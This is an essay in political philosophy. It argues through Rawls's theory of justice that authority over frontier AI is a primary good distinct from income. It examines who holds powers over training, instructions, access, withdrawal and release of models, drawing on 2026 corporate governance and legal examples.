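# Control over AI as a Rawlsian Primary Good Distinct from Income and Wealth

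## Rawls's two principles and his list of primary goods

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher best known for justice as fairness, a theory of how the main institutions of a democratic society should distribute rights, opportunities, authority and income. He called these primary goods and listed the authority that goes with offices separately from income and wealth. The separation matters for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, because a small group could hold wide authority over such systems while making everyone else richer.

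Suppose that in arrangement A, public institutions answerable to voters share control of the leading AI, and the least advantaged people have $30,000 a year. In arrangement B, five people control it, and the least advantaged have $60,000 a year. Control means authority to decide how to build, instruct, release, use or stop a frontier system. It differs from access, which is permission to use the system, and from benefit, which is income from it. Everyone else in B may have plenty of access and benefit, but they have no control. The question is whether the extra $30,000 for the least advantaged can justify the five people's control.

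Rawls's theory applies three tests in order, and the one concerning income comes last. Popular summaries often reduce the theory to roughly a ranking by the income of the poorest. Of the two arrangements, that ranking would clearly favor B.

### The basic structure and the original position

Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure, a society's main political, social and economic institutions taken as one system. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) included in it the constitution with its independent courts, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the family in some form. He started there because these institutions shape people's prospects, and even their ambitions, from birth, and because a long run of bargains that each look fair can gather wealth into a few hands until the conditions for fair bargaining no longer hold. The five in B may have reached their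 position through honest contracts with investors, engineers and customers, but Rawls would still ask what the system as a whole has become.

The principles do not apply directly to the internal life of associations. A church, for example, may excommunicate heretics but may not burn them. A defender of B could therefore reply that the five merely run a company, and that a company's chain of command is its own affair. The strength of this reply depends on how much of social life relies on the AI. It looks weak if the AI is transformative, meaning it could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Rawls deliberately left the boundary of the basic structure imprecise, because a sharp definition might prejudge conditions he could not foresee.

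To find principles for this structure, Rawls asked what people would agree to if none of them could skew the agreement in their own favor. He called this imagined choice the original position. The parties choose from behind a veil of ignorance, meaning that they do not know their class, race, sex, talents or religion, or what they want out of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they also know nothing of their own society's history or wealth, but they know general facts of economics, psychology and political science.

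The veil takes away bargaining power. Rawls denies that "to persons according to their threat advantage" is a basis of political justice. If one of B's five negotiated with full knowledge, he could hold out for favourable terms, since everybody else needs the systems he controls. Behind the veil he does not know that he is one of the five, so he cannot use this leverage. Rawls used the hypothetical agreement behind the veil as a thought experiment to work out what terms people who regard one another as free and equal would count as fair.

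Each party acts as a trustee for a citizen and tries, without envy, to secure the best share for that citizen. The parties therefore will not reject B merely because the five have so much more than the rest. They can object to B only if it leaves the other citizens without something they need.

### The two principles and their lexical order

Rawls gave the two principles their final wording in the 2001 book. The first gives every citizen "the same indefeasible claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", so long as everyone can have the same scheme. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they meet two conditions. They must be "attached to offices and positions open to all" under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". The second condition is the difference principle.

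Rawls specifies the basic liberties by a list: freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties such as voting, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) does not include the right to own means of production, so the five cannot defend their control of the data centres as a basic liberty. The first principle also guarantees the fair value of the political liberties, which means that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly equal chances of political influence, whatever their wealth.

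Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects of attaining an office, whatever class they come from. Removing legal barriers does not satisfy this principle if class still affects those prospects.

The difference principle compares whole schemes of cooperation and selects the feasible scheme whose worst-off group does best. Rawls drew this as a curve that starts from equal pay for two groups. As the better-placed group earns more, the extra pay covers training and acts as an incentive, so output grows and the other group gains too. Past a certain point, the better-placed group can gain only while the other loses, and the curve turns down. The difference principle selects the top of the curve.

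So even if only the difference principle applied, the five would have to show both that $60,000 exceeds $30,000 and that no third scheme, such as one with shared control and $65,000, does better.

The three requirements do not trade off against one another. Rawls put them in lexical order, which takes its name from the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because the first letter decides, and nothing later in the word can change that. Likewise a lower principle counts only once the higher one is satisfied or does not apply. Rawls used the device twice, "one lexical ordering within another":

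1. The first principle, with its equal basic liberties, ranks above the whole of the second.
2. Within the second principle, fair equality of opportunity ranks above the difference principle.

Suppose B denies the other citizens an equal political liberty. Under Rawls's lexical ranking, neither the $60,000 nor even $600,000 would justify this, because no amount of income can compensate for a lost liberty. Rawls noted that, in general, no continuous utility function can represent such a ranking.

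Rawls had such bargains in mind when he imagined people who seem willing to give up certain political rights for large economic returns, and he wrote that "it is this kind of exchange which the two principles rule out". In the later book he added that a society may not deny a group political liberties on the ground that the group might block policies needed for growth. The five could be tempted by that argument if they think voters would slow the AI down.

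The same rule applies one level lower, to fair equality of opportunity. Edmund Burke and G. W. F. Hegel both defended hereditary advantages for a governing class because they thought its rule served the whole society. Rawls replied that general benefit is not enough, and that they would have to show that removing the restriction would leave the excluded with even fewer opportunities. A defence of B based on the skill of the five and the income it produces is the same kind of argument as Burke's if equally able people have no fair chance of taking their places.

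Rawls also stated a looser "general conception" of justice, which permits an inequality in any primary good, including liberty, provided that everyone gains. Under that conception, the five might only need to offer enough money. Rawls mostly set it aside in favour of the ordered principles, but he held that their order presupposes reasonably favourable circumstances, in which the obstacles to constitutional government lie mainly in political culture and entrenched interests rather than in a lack of means, education or administrative skill. In a note, he also allowed that a principle of basic needs might come before even the liberties, at least as far as people must have those needs met to understand and use their rights.

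A defender of B could try either opening, but neither looks promising when the least advantaged in A have $30,000 a year, especially as Rawls denied that the priority of liberty presupposes a high level of wealth. The defender would have a much better case if they had only $300 a year.

### The five primary goods

The principles need some measure of how well people are doing. Rawls measured it by their shares of primary goods, the social conditions and all-purpose means that citizens need as free and equal persons whatever their plans in life. Rawls listed five kinds:

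1. The basic rights and liberties.
2. Freedom to move and to choose an occupation, with a real variety of opportunities to choose from.
3. The "powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of authority and responsibility".
4. Income and wealth, which people can exchange for the means to almost any end.
5. The social bases of self-respect, meaning those features of institutions that normally give citizens a lively sense of their own worth. The public fact that everyone has equal basic rights is an example.

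Control over AI most obviously resembles the third kind, powers and prerogatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains "powers" here as the legal and other institutional abilities that come with a post, as distinct from a general capacity to influence people. Rawls said little more about these goods, and two standard reference works differ on how the principles treat them. The Stanford entry puts them under the difference principle together with income and wealth, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes that principle as primarily concerned with income and wealth. *A Theory of Justice* offers support for the first reading, since Rawls named authority there, along with income and wealth, as the goods that still vary once liberties are equal and opportunity is fair.

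If the measure includes authority, the $60,000 that the least advantaged receive under B is only part of what they have, and A might leave them better off overall with half the money. If it includes only income, B beats A at this stage, provided B has passed the two earlier tests.

Rawls could mostly pass over the difficulty because he assumed that people with more authority generally have more income too. If so, the same people are at the bottom whether we rank by income or by authority. That may well be true within B, where the five are presumably rich as well as powerful. But it does not help us choose between A and B, because the least advantaged gain income and lose their share of control in the move from A to B.

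Rawls compares people by their shares of primary goods, whereas utilitarians would compare them by happiness or satisfaction. He thought that citizens of a free society, who hold conflicting religious and moral views, could not agree on a complete account of what makes a life go well but could agree on a partial one, based on publicly observable things such as legal rights, available positions and expected income. He also rejected comparisons of satisfaction because he regarded people as able to adjust their aims to their circumstances. In his theory, once institutions are just, nobody measures how much satisfaction each person gets from a fair share.

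Rawls first presented primary goods as things that every rational person presumably wants. Critics then described ways of life in which one or another of these goods has no use, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Rawls responded in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) by tying the list to what people need as citizens, whom he conceives as having two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which lets them understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth wanting in life. Citizens need primary goods to develop and use both powers.

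The case against the five depends on whether the other citizens of B lack something that free and equal persons need, and a person can lack such a thing without missing it. A survey showing that people in B are content, or that few of them want any say over AI, would therefore not clear the five, and widespread resentment would not be enough to condemn them.

### The order of judgment

Since income comes last, a judgment on B has to start with a list of the powers the five hold, not with the $60,000. The list is needed because the power to set a system's instructions may call for different treatment from the power to sell it. The next step is to classify each power. A power over elections or public debate may fall under the first principle, a post with public responsibilities looks like an office, and a right to profits alone looks like wealth. The principles then apply in order, starting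 with equal political liberty, then access to the controlling positions, and then the difference principle.

The five consider the offer of money only after that, and they must say which loss the extra $30,000 is meant to make up for. They can check their answer against the original position, where parties who might turn out to be anyone would have to accept it. They consider institutions last. A and B are two of many possible arrangements, and another way of sharing control might keep most of the money.

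## What Rawls said about powers of office, and what he left out

Rawls worked on his list of primary goods for some thirty years but wrote only a few sentences about the powers and prerogatives of office. Any classification of the five's control over AI has to start from those sentences. The wording changed between editions, and a defender of B could cite the change as evidence that Rawls dropped authority from the list.

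### From "powers" to "authority"

In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls twice gave a short list of the chief primary goods, and both times he included "powers". The word is missing from both lists in the 1999 edition. Rawls changed related passages too:

| Passage | 1971 edition | 1999 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, section 11 | "rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth" | "rights, liberties, and opportunities, and income and wealth" |
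| Short list, section 15 | "rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth" | "rights, liberties, and opportunities, and income and wealth" |
| Goods that people hold unequally, section 15 | "powers and prerogatives of authority, and income and wealth" | "rights and prerogatives of authority, and income and wealth" |
| Inequalities that might benefit everyone, section 11 | "inequalities of wealth and organizational powers" | "inequalities of wealth and differences in authority" |
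| People whom Rawls expects to be better off in other ways, section 16 | "those higher in institutional forms" | "those with more responsibility in various associations" |

The last three rows show that Rawls kept authority in the theory and mostly changed what he called it, although the first two rows alone would support the defender of B. Rawls also still applied the second principle to organisations that use differences in authority and responsibility, though he cut the words "or chains of command".

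The dates also count against the defender. Rawls made these revisions in early 1975 for the German translation, so the 1999 text is older than the list of five primary goods, which he published in 1982 and repeated in 2001. "Powers" was on the list in 1971, had no entry of its own in 1975, and had a full entry from 1982 on. In 1982 Rawls presented the five kinds as the ones he had listed in *A Theory of Justice*.

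He never explained the change. His preface to the 1999 edition discusses the revisions to the basic liberties and to primary goods in general, but not this one. Perhaps he wanted to avoid confusion with the two "moral powers" of citizens, to which the same revisions tied the primary goods. This is a weak guess, since in 1982 he used both senses of "power" within a few pages. Oddly, he explains in both editions that he left self-respect off the short lists for simplicity, but the 1999 edition has no such note about authority.

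### Why citizens might need authority

In 1982, Rawls came closest to explaining why powers of office are a primary good when he wrote that positions of responsibility give scope to people's self-governing and social capacities. He did not argue for this claim, and said he would assume that the grounds for relying on primary goods other than the basic liberties were clear enough. Elsewhere he linked holding office to self-realization. In his 2001 list, he said what citizens need the other four primary goods for, but gave no reason for powers of office.

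The 1982 reason is hard to reconcile with Rawls's rejection of perfectionism, the view that institutions should promote a particular ideal of human life. If authority matters because exercising it makes someone a more complete person, citizens who would rather garden than sit on committees can fairly ask why institutions should promote that ideal. In *Justice in Production*, Hsieh (2008) finds the same obstacle for meaningful work, whose value Rawls recognised but left out of his argument for the basic structure. Celentano's thesis on justice in the division of labour draws a similar conclusion about Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, which holds that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more complex. In her view, the principle describes what it is rational to want but does not help distinguish just work from unjust work.

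A less demanding interpretation avoids the problem. "Self-governing capacities" could mean the ability to judge common rules and to answer for decisions, which citizens need for a working sense of justice. But then the case for authority as a primary good depends on whether people must in fact exercise authority to develop that ability.

Hsieh separates four claims about work that people tend to run together: that meaningful work is the only activity that develops the capacity for autonomy, that it is one of several that do, that work without meaning damages the capacity, and that the capacity fades without use. If meaningful work is the only such activity, or if work without meaning does damage, there is reason to care directly about how firms organise jobs. If it is one of several, people need only an adequate chance to develop the capacity somewhere in their lives.

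The same distinction applies to the citizens of B. If serving on a school board or running a union branch develops the same abilities, they lose little of this good when five people keep control of the AI. They lose much more if the boards and branches now only carry out the AI's recommendations. The evidence that Hsieh reports does not settle which is the case. The philosopher Adina Schwartz drew on research by Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler to argue that routine jobs leave people less able, and less inclined, to plan the rest of their lives. Those findings are about the effects of people's own jobs, but most citizens of B would be affected by decisions that other people make in their jobs.

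### Income as a stand-in for authority

Rawls listed authority as a primary good in 2001, but a page later he left it out when identifying the least advantaged. In a society where basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure, he wrote, the least advantaged are "those belonging to the income class with the lowest expectations". He called this the "simplest form of the difference principle". He labelled the axes of his graph with an index of primary goods, but in a note beneath the graph he told readers to interpret the index as a person's prospects of income and wealth over a complete life.

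Even with a fuller index, the graph would not represent authority well. Each curve belongs to one scheme of cooperation, which includes the rules that divide the work and assign people their roles. Only wages and salaries change along a curve, so who gives orders to whom changes only when society moves to a different curve. A and B lie on different curves, and in the simplest form of the principle, the authority of the five would count only through its effect on the $60,000.

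"Simplest form" implies there could be a fuller one, but Rawls never worked out a version that gave authority a weight. His practical reason in 1971 was that assuming authority and income go together allowed him "to avoid an index problem", the problem of weighing different primary goods against one another. He thought the assumption "safe enough". In the revised edition he kept the assumption but dropped the remark about the index. He also dropped two comments from section 15, that power and wealth tend to go together and that people with the least authority tend to have the lowest incomes.

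Rawls had another reason for setting authority aside. He judged the basic structure from two kinds of position, that of the equal citizen and that of someone at a given level of income and wealth, and he supposed that people enter most other positions voluntarily. Since a clerk chooses to work under a manager, for example, Rawls saw no need to judge the basic structure from the clerk's position.

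Late in life Rawls was less comfortable with this. Hsieh notes that in the 2001 book, responding to Marx's critique of liberalism, Rawls conceded that he had not considered the importance of democracy in the workplace and in setting the general course of the economy. He called this a major difficulty and allowed that the long-run prospects of a just constitutional regime might depend on it, but he did not pursue it further.

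### When authority and income come apart

Rawls was arguably entitled to neglect authority. If the people with the least income and wealth also have the least authority, adding authority to the index would start an argument about weights without changing who counts as worst off. The two prior principles have also already ruled out the most dangerous inequalities of power.

This works for identifying the worst-off within one society, provided that authority comes in many small grades. B does not meet that condition. Neither a surgeon earning $600,000 nor a cleaner earning $60,000 has any control over the leading AI. Income still ranks the surgeon above the cleaner, but we can no longer infer anything about their authority from it.

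Transfers further weaken the link between income and authority. If the government taxes the five and sends everyone a cheque, incomes at the bottom rise but nobody gains or loses authority. The bigger the cheque, the worse income becomes as a guide to who has power. Any offer of money for lost control has this effect, so the defender of B cannot ignore authority on the grounds that it correlates with income while also offering $30,000 to make up for the lack of it.

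The assumption about voluntary positions also looks shaky. An engineer can resign from the five's company, but a citizen whose bank, hospital and employer all run on its AI has no way to opt out.

### Which offices count, and how to measure them

Rawls had posts outside government in mind too, since he mentioned both political authority and responsibility in associations when he assumed that authority goes with other advantages. He did not say how far down the hierarchy the good extends, or whether it covers every kind of association. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State*, propose counting more corporate institutions as part of the basic structure because the welfare state has declined. By the same logic, a company that took over functions everybody depends on would come under Rawls's principles of justice even if its legal form stayed the same.

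Arnold (2012), in *The difference principle at work*, specifies the good much more fully by looking for it in ordinary jobs. According to Celentano, he starts from Rawls's powers and prerogatives of office and arrives at the idea that jobs carry "unequal packages of the primary goods of authority, responsibility, and complexity". Celentano explains that if work belongs in the index of primary goods, the difference principle governs it, and inequalities at work are just only if they improve the position of the worst off in the division of labour. Steep workplace hierarchies would then need the same kind of justification as large differences in pay.

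It helps to keep Arnold's three components separate when judging B, because if we added them together, a high score for complexity could hide a lack of authority. The five's engineers may have fascinating and difficult work, and may answer for it when something breaks, without any say in whether the company releases the system. A bigger limitation is that Arnold's packages come with jobs, so his account as it stands leaves out most people who live under the five's decisions, because they do not work for the five.

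Celentano thinks that a measure of this kind is necessary but not enough. She denies that income can stand in for justice at work, and she doubts that distributing positions more fairly would be enough to make work just, because work consists partly of relationships, norms and ways of running an organisation. Authority seems a clear example, because a person can have more money without anyone else having to obey him, but his authority over others consists in their having to do as he decides.

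She also describes a disagreement among commentators over whether Rawls's theory can accommodate reforms to the organisation of work. Arnold, Hsieh and Martin O'Neill are among those who think it can, while Schwartz and Iris Marion Young are among those who think it does not or cannot. Lindblom (2011), in *The structure of a Rawlsian theory of just work*, sides with the first group. He would first settle what justice in society as a whole requires of working conditions, and only then ask what else justice requires in the workplace.

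None of this supplies a unit of measurement. Rawls's only procedure was to imagine a representative member of the least advantaged group and ask which combination of primary goods it would be rational for that person to prefer. He admitted that the answer would rest on intuitive estimates.

### Holding power or having a say

The choice between A and B may depend on whether having a say over office-holders counts as having the powers of office, a question Rawls never addressed. His phrase "powers and prerogatives of offices" suggests that only office-holders have this primary good. In A, the officials who run the public institutions hold the offices. Ordinary voters in A hold none, and neither do ordinary citizens of B. On this reading, the least advantaged have no authority over AI in either arrangement, so A offers them no more of this good than B does, and B gives them more income. Anyone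 who thinks A gives its citizens more of this good has to show that a say over office-holders counts.

The 1971 text gives some support for the wider reading. Rawls asked readers to imagine a starting point at which everyone has an equal share of all the social primary goods, which then included powers. He then asked whether inequalities in "organizational powers" would leave everyone better off than at the start. This suggests that people can share power equally without each holding a special post. The support is limited, because people would also have equal powers if nobody had any.

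Control over AI could also be counted twice. Rawls treated equal citizenship as a position, but he put the right to vote, which comes with it, among the basic liberties. If the citizens of A control the AI only through elections, their say may already count under the first principle. The third primary good would then add something only where people have a say in bodies outside the state, such as companies.

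Writers on the workplace have thought more about this than Rawls did. *Relational Egalitarianism Institutionalism and Workplace Hierarchy* (2016) describes the view that workers who can vote a manager out are not dominated when they follow the manager's orders, much as citizens are not dominated by laws that an elected legislature passes. On this view, people need the power to remove whoever is in charge, which they can have without holding an office. The paper then questions whether democratic control of a firm always secures equal relations inside it.

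Kim, in *Subjection to Authority in the Workplace*, argues that subjection to authority is unjust only when it lacks adequate justification. Kim also rejects the standard account, on which workers are subject to managers because managers issue orders backed by sanctions. This matters for B because the five may never give the public an order, but they decide how the AI behaves, and other people have to arrange their lives around it. On the standard account, the citizens of B would hardly be subject to the five.

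Hsieh also separates two claims that ownership usually combines, control and benefit, and concentrates on control. He points out that Rawls counted neither private ownership of the means of production nor an equal part in controlling them as a basic right. So the five cannot defend their control as a basic right, and the other citizens cannot demand a share of it on that ground.

That still leaves room for a claim of justice. Hsieh distinguishes basic rights, which the constitution protects, from the fundamental structure of the economy and from ordinary legislation, and requirements of justice can arise at all three levels. For justice to require a reform, he holds that a theory like Rawls's must provide a positive reason for it, not merely be compatible with it. Rawls's brief remark about self-governing capacities is an obvious place to look for a reason to share control of AI, but it would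 need much more argument than he gave it.

An earlier article by Hsieh, from 2005, deals with what its title calls workplace republicanism. In the republican tradition, people are unfree when somebody can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A republican might be satisfied if the citizens of B could contest the five's decisions before an independent body. Someone who thinks people need authority to develop their capacities would probably want the citizens to help make the decisions.

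## Listing the powers that control of frontier AI gives

In arrangement B, the five's control of the leading AI includes several decisions that a company may leave to different people. The table lists six powers over a frontier system and who typically held them at the large American developers in late 2026.

| Power | Who holds it | Who outside the company can overrule them | Whether it brings income |
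|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model, or delay training | Chief executive and senior researchers | Nobody routinely, though suppliers of chips and data centres could refuse to serve them | Only once the company sells or uses the model; delay costs money |
| Write the model's standing instructions | Executives and the staff they appoint | Legislatures and courts, where the instructions lead to unlawful conduct | Indirectly, because customers pay for a model that behaves well |
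| Choose who may use a model | Executives | Governments, through security and trade law, and courts | Yes, since this includes the power to sell |
| Use unreleased models internally | Executives and research staff | Nobody routinely, and few outsiders know of the use | Indirectly, through better products |
| Withdraw service | Executives, within the limits of contracts | Courts that enforce the contracts | No, it usually loses a customer |
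| Release or withhold the weights | Executives | Governments before release, nobody afterwards | Withholding protects sales |

A board of directors can also overrule the executives on any power in the table, usually by replacing them, so whoever chooses the directors has some indirect control over all six.

### Training a model or delaying it

In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put off training its next model. Its chief executive had called for a slowdown in AI development in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation and described steps the company was already taking "voluntarily and unilaterally".

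The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. The company wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security or safety incident had prompted the decision.

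Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to approve the delay, and it could just as freely have started on time. Its public documents were little help in predicting the choice. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, concluded that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own and would wait for the rest of the industry.

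Competition limits this power more than any regulator does. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He can delay Claude, but the others can carry on. The five in B control the leading AI outright, so their decision to delay, or to refuse a delay that voters wanted, would bind everybody. They therefore have much more of this power than any current chief executive.

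Anthropic has also brought in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees. This access should help them find problems, but they would need separate authority to stop a training run.

### Writing the standing instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made this change because more capable models need judgment in situations that their instructions do not address.

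OpenAI, developers and users can all instruct an OpenAI model, but they have unequal authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers who build applications direct the model within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developer. For example, a bank could restrict its assistant to questions about accounts, and a customer could ask for answers in Spanish, but neither could change OpenAI's boundaries.

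The company also changed some defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. It added defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. A default affects everyone who does not know how to change it or does not bother to, even though it may look trivial in one conversation.

The move from rules to values also shifts this power within the company. A broad value leaves more to the people who train the model and judge whether its behaviour fits than a detailed rule does, because the person who drafted the rule has largely settled the case. Citizens therefore learn less about who decides from reading the Spec than they would if it were a list of rules. This power is still the easiest of the six to criticise from outside, because the text is public.

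### Choosing who may use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with unusual hacking ability, only to organisations it selected, so they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

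Anthropic had a serious reason to restrict the model, but it also decided which organisations could use the model to repair their software first. For about two months, a private company rationed a security tool much as a government might ration a scarce vaccine. On June 9 the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

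A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from the public. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The company set this limit itself and can presumably lift it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the stock market filing, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI helps to build its own successors. If that is right, internal use may be worth more than any sale, since the company with the best unreleased model can train the next one faster.

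Internal use is also the hardest power for outsiders to challenge, because they may not know that the model exists. If the five in B gave everyone free access to one model and kept a much stronger one for themselves, a survey of who uses AI would show equality.

### Setting conditions and withdrawing service

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows who can overrule a developer on permitted uses, and how. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company then sought assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

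When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

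The appeals court allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic and to make its contractors stop too, but it did not order the company to permit the two uses. Anthropic kept its conditions, at a cost that it puts in the billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). So the government could make a refusal very expensive without taking over the decision. Many companies would give in at that price, and for them the result would hardly differ from being ordered to comply.

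The majority also worried about the power to withdraw. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Both concerns are reasonable, and both are about who decides when a system stops. An army can look for another supplier while several companies compete. Nobody in B could look for another supplier, and a threat by the five to switch off hospitals or payment systems would be far more serious than a threat by any one company now.

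### Releasing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computers, can run the model without asking its developer. A developer that publishes the weights therefore gives up most of its other powers over that model. It can no longer withdraw the model or choose its users, and other people can retrain the model to follow different instructions.

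A licence preserves a little of this control. When Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023, it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission. Meta could sue a company that ignored the condition, but it could not turn off the company's copy of the model.

Theft of the weights has much the same effect as release without anyone at the developer deciding on it, which is why weight security was one reason for Anthropic's delay. Release is also the only power on the list that gives outsiders control as well as access, since people who run their own copy decide how it works. They still have no say over the next model, and they may lack the computers to run the current one.

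### Who chooses the people who decide

Company documents show who can appoint and dismiss the holders of these powers, and Anthropic's are unusually explicit. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, calls the arrangement a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, holds a single special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic arranged for this power to grow in stages, from one director out of five to two and then three. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will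 really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They could not have ordered the six-week delay, but to get a delay they could have chosen directors who would replace the chief executive.

Anthropic's seven founders hold another special share, Class F, through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares if no majority of the founders agrees, and the share lapses once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

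These rules give public shareholders very little say. If all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, at least four must be on the same side, so the public's votes can decide the matter only when a founder abstains or some have left. If only three founders remain, two of them would be a majority and could cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. Those two would be fewer than the five people in B, but their power would be narrower because the Trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

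The other large developers have simpler structures, as their own documents and announcements from 2025 and 2026 show:

| Developer | Who can choose the directors | What share of the company they own |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses most; the founders choose the rest | Trustees: none through the Trust's share. Founders: roughly a tenth between them |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | About 26 per cent at the October 2025 restructuring |
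| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025 | About 13 per cent |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 | A little over a tenth |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner since February 2026; Elon Musk held most of SpaceX's votes before it went public in June | Musk: less than half of SpaceX |

Meta and Alphabet get this result by giving founders' shares ten votes each. OpenAI gets it through its foundation's right to appoint and remove the operating company's directors. The foundation also kept a safety committee with authority to halt a release. At the time of the restructuring, however, nearly all the same people sat on both boards, so if the foundation's directors had used their power to remove the company's directors, they would mostly have been removing themselves.

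None of these documents covers suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large depends on the suppliers who run the data centres, even if they have no vote.

### Where authority and money come apart

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that its public offering was 980 million ordinary shares at $83 each. The company sold about 956 million, and existing shareholders sold the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the total as $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The buyers got a claim on the company's future profits but almost no authority. Anthropic warned them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly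 hold another class of shares, which has the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, choose most of the directors of one of the most valuable companies in the world, but the Trust's Class T share entitles them to none of the company's profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security analyst Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty.

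Public officials can also have authority over AI without a financial stake in it. Hegseth, Lin and Katsas all helped decide where people could use Claude. Their power to do so came from public office, and holding shares would have been a reason to keep them off the case.

The founders have both authority and money, but their authority does not depend on their money. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent of the company, which would not ordinarily give anyone control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If they all do so, they will be much less rich, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1 per cent of the votes.

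If the five in B had share classes like these, a wealth tax could take the shares that carry money and leave them the ones that carry authority, which have no economic rights and perhaps no taxable value. Rawls's assumption that authority and income go together fails here, because a person can hold either without the other.

### Mistaking access or a title for control

Access to a frontier model can be valuable without giving control over it. The organisations that received Mythos Preview had something their competitors wanted, but Anthropic decided who else got it and for how long. Paying subscribers are in an even weaker position. Users direct a model's work, and an application developer may direct it for thousands of customers, so they have some authority over their own uses, but not over the limits that apply to everyone. The public therefore does not control an AI merely because millions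 of people give it instructions.

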